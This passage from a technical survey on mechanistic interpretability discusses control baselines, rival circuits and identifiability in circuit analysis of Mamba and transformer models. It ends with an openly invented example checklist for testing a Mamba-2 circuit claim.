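Random sets of whole components can do much better. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that runs several checks on the same circuit. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, a circuit had a faithfulness score of 1.000 when the rest of the model carried corrupted values, but its task score was only 1.2 times that of a random subgraph of equal size. In Llama-3.2-1B, where faithfulness was also 1.000, the ratio was 7.2, so faithfulness alone would not have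 distinguished the two circuits.

### Matching heads by activity

Random heads may be a poor comparison for a circuit made of unusually active heads, because silencing active heads may disrupt later layers more, regardless of what information those heads carry. A magnitude-matched control therefore compares the circuit with other highly active components.

To test whether the state sink matters beyond the start of a text, Jiang and Zhang compared the opening-marker specialists, described earlier, with other units as a control. They hid a fact in 1,024 tokens of text and tested whether the model could retrieve it, with ten trials at each of three depths. A trial succeeded if the average loss on the answer's tokens was below 3 nats.

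For the magnitude-matched control, they took the same number of non-specialists from each layer, choosing those with the largest average timestep signal.

| Ablated units | Mamba-1 2.8B: success | Mamba-1 2.8B: loss | Mamba-2 2.7B: success | Mamba-2 2.7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.03 |
| Specialists | 0% | 8.67 | 0% | 9.70 |
| Random non-specialists | 100% | 0.18 | 100% | 0.02 |
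| Most active non-specialists | 0% | 9.44 | 100% | 0.54 |

Judged against the random control, the specialists appear essential to retrieval in both models, and other units do not. The magnitude-matched control gives different results for the two models. In Mamba-1, ablating active non-specialists did slightly more damage than ablating the specialists, so the failure can't be attributed to specialisation for the opening marker. In Mamba-2, retrieval still met the success threshold after the control ablation, which supports a special role for the specialists. However, the loss rose from 0.03 to 0.54 nats, which the threshold doesn't capture.

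This evidence has two weaknesses. The random control is a single draw, so it doesn't show how often random sets would break retrieval. The activity match uses the timestep signal, which had little effect on Mamba-2's loss in Jiang and Zhang's own experiments. A stricter control would match heads on the size of their output, because silencing a head removes its output.

### A second set of heads

Jiang and Zhang then tested whether the specialists in Mamba-2 were the only heads that could account for the effect. The procedure has four steps:

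1. Select set A, the opening-marker specialists. There are 251 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 254 in the 2.7-billion-parameter one.
2. Select set B, an equal number of heads, by a different rule that takes the most strongly activated heads.
3. Count the heads that the sets share. There are 11 in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one.
4. Silence the output of A, of B, of the shared heads, and of each set without the shared heads. Compare each result with the average for 30 random sets of the same size.

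The overlap is no larger than expected by chance. The 254 specialists are about 5% of the larger model's heads, so two random sets of that size would share about 13. In the smaller model, the expected overlap is about 20.

The table shows how much more silencing the heads increased the loss, in nats, than silencing random heads did. A negative number means that silencing the heads did less damage.

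| Model and scored tokens | All of A | All of B | Shared heads | A without shared | B without shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after opening marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after opening marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B has at least as large an effect as A in every row. The shared heads have a large effect for their number, but in each row, ablating the unshared heads of at least one set also does more damage than ablating random heads. Jiang and Zhang conclude that their original rule found an important set of heads but not the only one.

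The separate rows support a more limited conclusion. In the smaller model, ablating the 240 specialists outside the overlap does less damage than ablating random heads, so A's advantage over a random set depends on the 11 heads it shares with B. In the larger model, after the opening marker, it is B's advantage that depends on the shared heads. Newlines in the larger model are the only case where the heads unique to A and the heads unique to B both matter more than random heads.

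Silencing either A or B raises the loss even though most of the other set still works, so these results don't show that the two are alternative circuits. Both probably contain parts of a larger mechanism, in which case the specialists are an incomplete circuit.

### Similar activity and different effects

Another possible shortcut is to assume that heads with similar activity do the same job. Jiang and Zhang tested this on "dual" heads, which respond to exactly two of the four token classes and make up 27% to 35% of the heads in these models. They measured how similar the heads' timestep signals are before the opening marker and before newlines, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Dual heads scored 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.89 in the larger one, compared with 0.53 and 0.54 for the specialists.

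The dual heads' scores no longer look high when compared with a null, the score expected without any special relationship. Random heads matched for number and depth scored 0.82 and 0.86, and heads that respond to three or more classes scored 0.90 and 0.91. Cosine similarity tends to be high when most of the numbers are positive, as they are in these signals. For example, (1, 3) and (2, 2) have a similarity of 0.89.

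Ablation distinguishes the sets more clearly. On Wikipedia newlines in the larger model, silencing the specialists raised the loss by 7.42 nats more than silencing random heads did, while silencing the dual heads raised it by 5.79 nats less. Silencing both sets together raised the loss by 9.36 nats, more than the 6.63-nat sum of their separate effects. The dual heads may therefore have a useful function that ablation reveals only when the specialists are silenced too.

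The results of such comparisons can depend on which heads the random sets are drawn from. The first control for the dual heads excluded dual heads but could include specialists, which made the random sets more damaging to ablate. Excluding specialists too changed the dual heads' newline result in the smaller model from −1.08 to 0.11 nats. In the larger model, the result barely changed, from −5.79 to −6.02 nats.

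### Other text and the limits of the intervals

Jiang and Zhang selected all their heads on Wikipedia text and then measured the heads' effects on the Pile, which also includes code, books and web pages. After the opening marker, the specialists' effect carried over well. Relative to random heads, it was 1.12 nats on Wikipedia and 1.11 on the Pile in the smaller model, and 1.84 and 2.26 in the larger one. For newlines, it fell from 3.11 to 0.75 in the smaller model and from 7.42 to 1.57 in the larger one. Newlines have a regular role in Wikipedia articles but many different roles in code and poetry, which may explain the drop.

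This check shows that the heads still matter on other text, but not that the same rule would select them on the Pile. The researchers ran the two-set test only on Wikipedia and added it after their main experiment.

Jiang and Zhang calculated the main confidence intervals by resampling the 30 random sets, so the intervals include uncertainty about the control average but not about which documents to score or which heads count as specialists. The two-set test does resample the documents, but it also treats the selected heads as fixed. Jiang and Zhang did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

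They suggest that the problem arises in Mamba-2 because all channels in a head share one timestep, so each head has to serve several token classes and overlapping sets of heads share the work. To test whether coarser units alone could explain this, they grouped Mamba-1's channels at random. Even in groups of 64, the proportion of specialists stayed at about 29%, compared with 5% in Mamba-2. This is consistent with their explanation, but the two models also differ in head size, state size and training data. Mamba-1 has the problem too, since ablating two different sets of its channels destroyed retrieval. Comparing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention might be a cleaner test, because they differ mainly in whether channels share a decay.

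### The same problem in transformers and small networks

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

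Some of these 85 circuits may differ only in connections that have no effect, so there may be fewer than 85 distinct mechanisms. But the researchers found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest circuit. The median number of explanations also grew with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

Larger models show the same pattern in a milder form. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* all perform one task, continuing a sequence of words from earlier in the prompt. The researchers varied how common the words were and repeated each search three times with different words. In the largest model, two circuits found using equally common words shared on average only 38% of their combined edges. Yet in all five models, a circuit worked about as well on the words from another search as on those from its own.

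Removing any one of these circuits reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero, so they can't be fully independent routes. They share a common core. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appear for at least three of the five word groups recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear for all five groups is too strict, since in the largest model those edges recover only 14%. Repeating a search and keeping the edges most runs select is therefore a reasonable way to separate the stable part of a circuit from the algorithm's arbitrary choices.

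A circuit may also be stable but not specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five transformers. They formed each task's circuit from the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Their random control matched the circuit in size and in its mix of heads and blocks. Matching the mix matters because removing a whole feed-forward block usually does more harm than removing one head.

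For most of these circuits, ablation hurt performance more than ablating the random control did. Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks, a comparison that a random control cannot replace. With their main search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits mostly contained components that every task needs.

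Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they were inconsistent. For the typical task and model, only 4% of the neurons selected for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. The circuits also depended on the search method. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than circuits that one method found for two different tasks (0.56).

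In recurrent models, layer 0 of Qwen3.5-0.8B and the Encode block that Zeng and colleagues studied are probably general-purpose parts that would appear in the circuits of many tasks. A random control would confirm that they matter, but it would take a second task to show whether they are specific to the behaviour being studied.

Seth and colleagues combine many of these comparisons in six checks. Two measure faithfulness with different replacement methods. The other four test whether the search finds the same circuit on new samples, whether the circuit survives changes in wording, whether it outperforms circuits of equal size, and whether it works on a related task. An optional seventh check repeats the search to measure how consistently an intervention based on the circuit works.

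On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, one search method produced a circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two faithfulness checks. Of its 15 highest-ranked components, 12 were feed-forward blocks, and none were among the 15 attention heads in the published circuit. The faithfulness scores alone would not have shown how much the two circuits differ. The paper's tests across model families cover only transformers.

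### Does a rival refute a circuit claim?

One answer is that a rival circuit refutes only the claim that the first circuit is unique. If silencing a set of heads destroys retrieval and silencing fair controls does not, those heads matter to retrieval, even if others do too. Méloux and colleagues note that a practical standard may require no more than this. An explanation that correctly predicts the model's behavior or the effect of an intervention can be useful even if another explanation does so equally well.

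On the other view, a rival explanation refutes a claim about how the model works. A model can compute XOR by finding that at least one input is true and ruling out the case where both are, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These are different procedures, and evidence that fits both equally well does not establish either. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want this kind of understanding, including a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out.

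Both answers can be right because they apply to different claims. The claim that these heads affect newline prediction remains true if a second set is found, but the claim that they are where the model handles newlines does not. The difference also matters in practice, because someone who wants to detect when a model is using a name may need only one component that carries it, while someone who wants to remove the name has to find them all.

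### Models with planted circuits

In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.8 is good. Researchers can calibrate their scores on models built to contain a known circuit. The best-known collection of these, InterpBench, consists of small transformers. Geng and colleagues used models with known circuits to measure how often the worse circuit gets the higher faithfulness score.

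*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a related check on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. Ablations showed that six of the trained models used separate groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit search detected the difference. This makes the search's failure to find separate mechanisms for common and rare words more convincing.

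It is unclear whether anyone has built a comparable benchmark from recurrent language models. The nearest equivalents are the small GRUs and LSTMs that Csordás, Grant and their colleagues trained to copy or count. The researchers had to infer the solutions those networks learned.

A recurrent benchmark should be feasible because the Mamba update is simple enough to set by hand. For instance, one layer could have two heads that each store a name with a decay close to 1, and a third that counts tokens. The first two heads would then be the complete circuit for choosing the name. A good completeness test should reject either of these heads alone, and a good control should show that the third head does not affect which name the model chooses.

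### A checklist for one Mamba-2 claim

Suppose a researcher claims that 12 heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 carry the missing name in the necklace sentence. The intact model's logit difference is 4 on the "Lucas" prompt and −4 on the "Martha" prompt. Before running any tests, the researcher should decide which prompts and measure to use and what result would count as failure.

The main intervention copies the heads' writes from the "Martha" prompt at the changed name and the three tokens after it. It includes those three tokens because the short convolution would otherwise carry the original name into the state. All the results below are invented.

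| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the 12 heads' writes | Logit difference falls from 4 to −1 | The heads carry much of the information about the name |
| Do the same for 100 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer | Between 3.5 and 4.1 | The number and depth of the heads do not explain the fall |
| Use 100 sets that also match the heads' decay and the size of their writes | Between 2.6 and 4.0 | Slow decay and large writes explain only a small part of it |
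| Replace the 12 heads' writes with their means on a subject–verb agreement task | Accuracy falls from 95% to 94% | The heads are not needed for every task |
| Corrupt everything except the 12 heads | Faithfulness is 0.80 at 20 tokens and 0.55 at 200 | The circuit works much better on short prompts |
| Repeat the search on new sentences | It selects 9 of the 12 heads again | Most of the circuit is stable |
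| Select 12 heads by another rule, and copy in the writes of the 10 that are not in the first set | Logit difference falls from 4 to 1.5 | Other heads also carry the name |
| Copy in the writes of all 22 heads | Logit difference falls to −3.8 | The two sets together account for nearly all of the effect |

Matching control heads on decay is especially important in a recurrent model. A head whose state decays within five tokens can't carry a changed name to the end of the sentence, so a control group of such heads would be too easy to beat. The researcher can measure each head's average decay on ordinary text and draw control heads with similar values.

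With these results, the researcher could claim that the 12 heads and at least some of the 10 found by the second rule carry the name on short prompts of this kind, so it would be wrong to call the original 12 "the indirect-object circuit".
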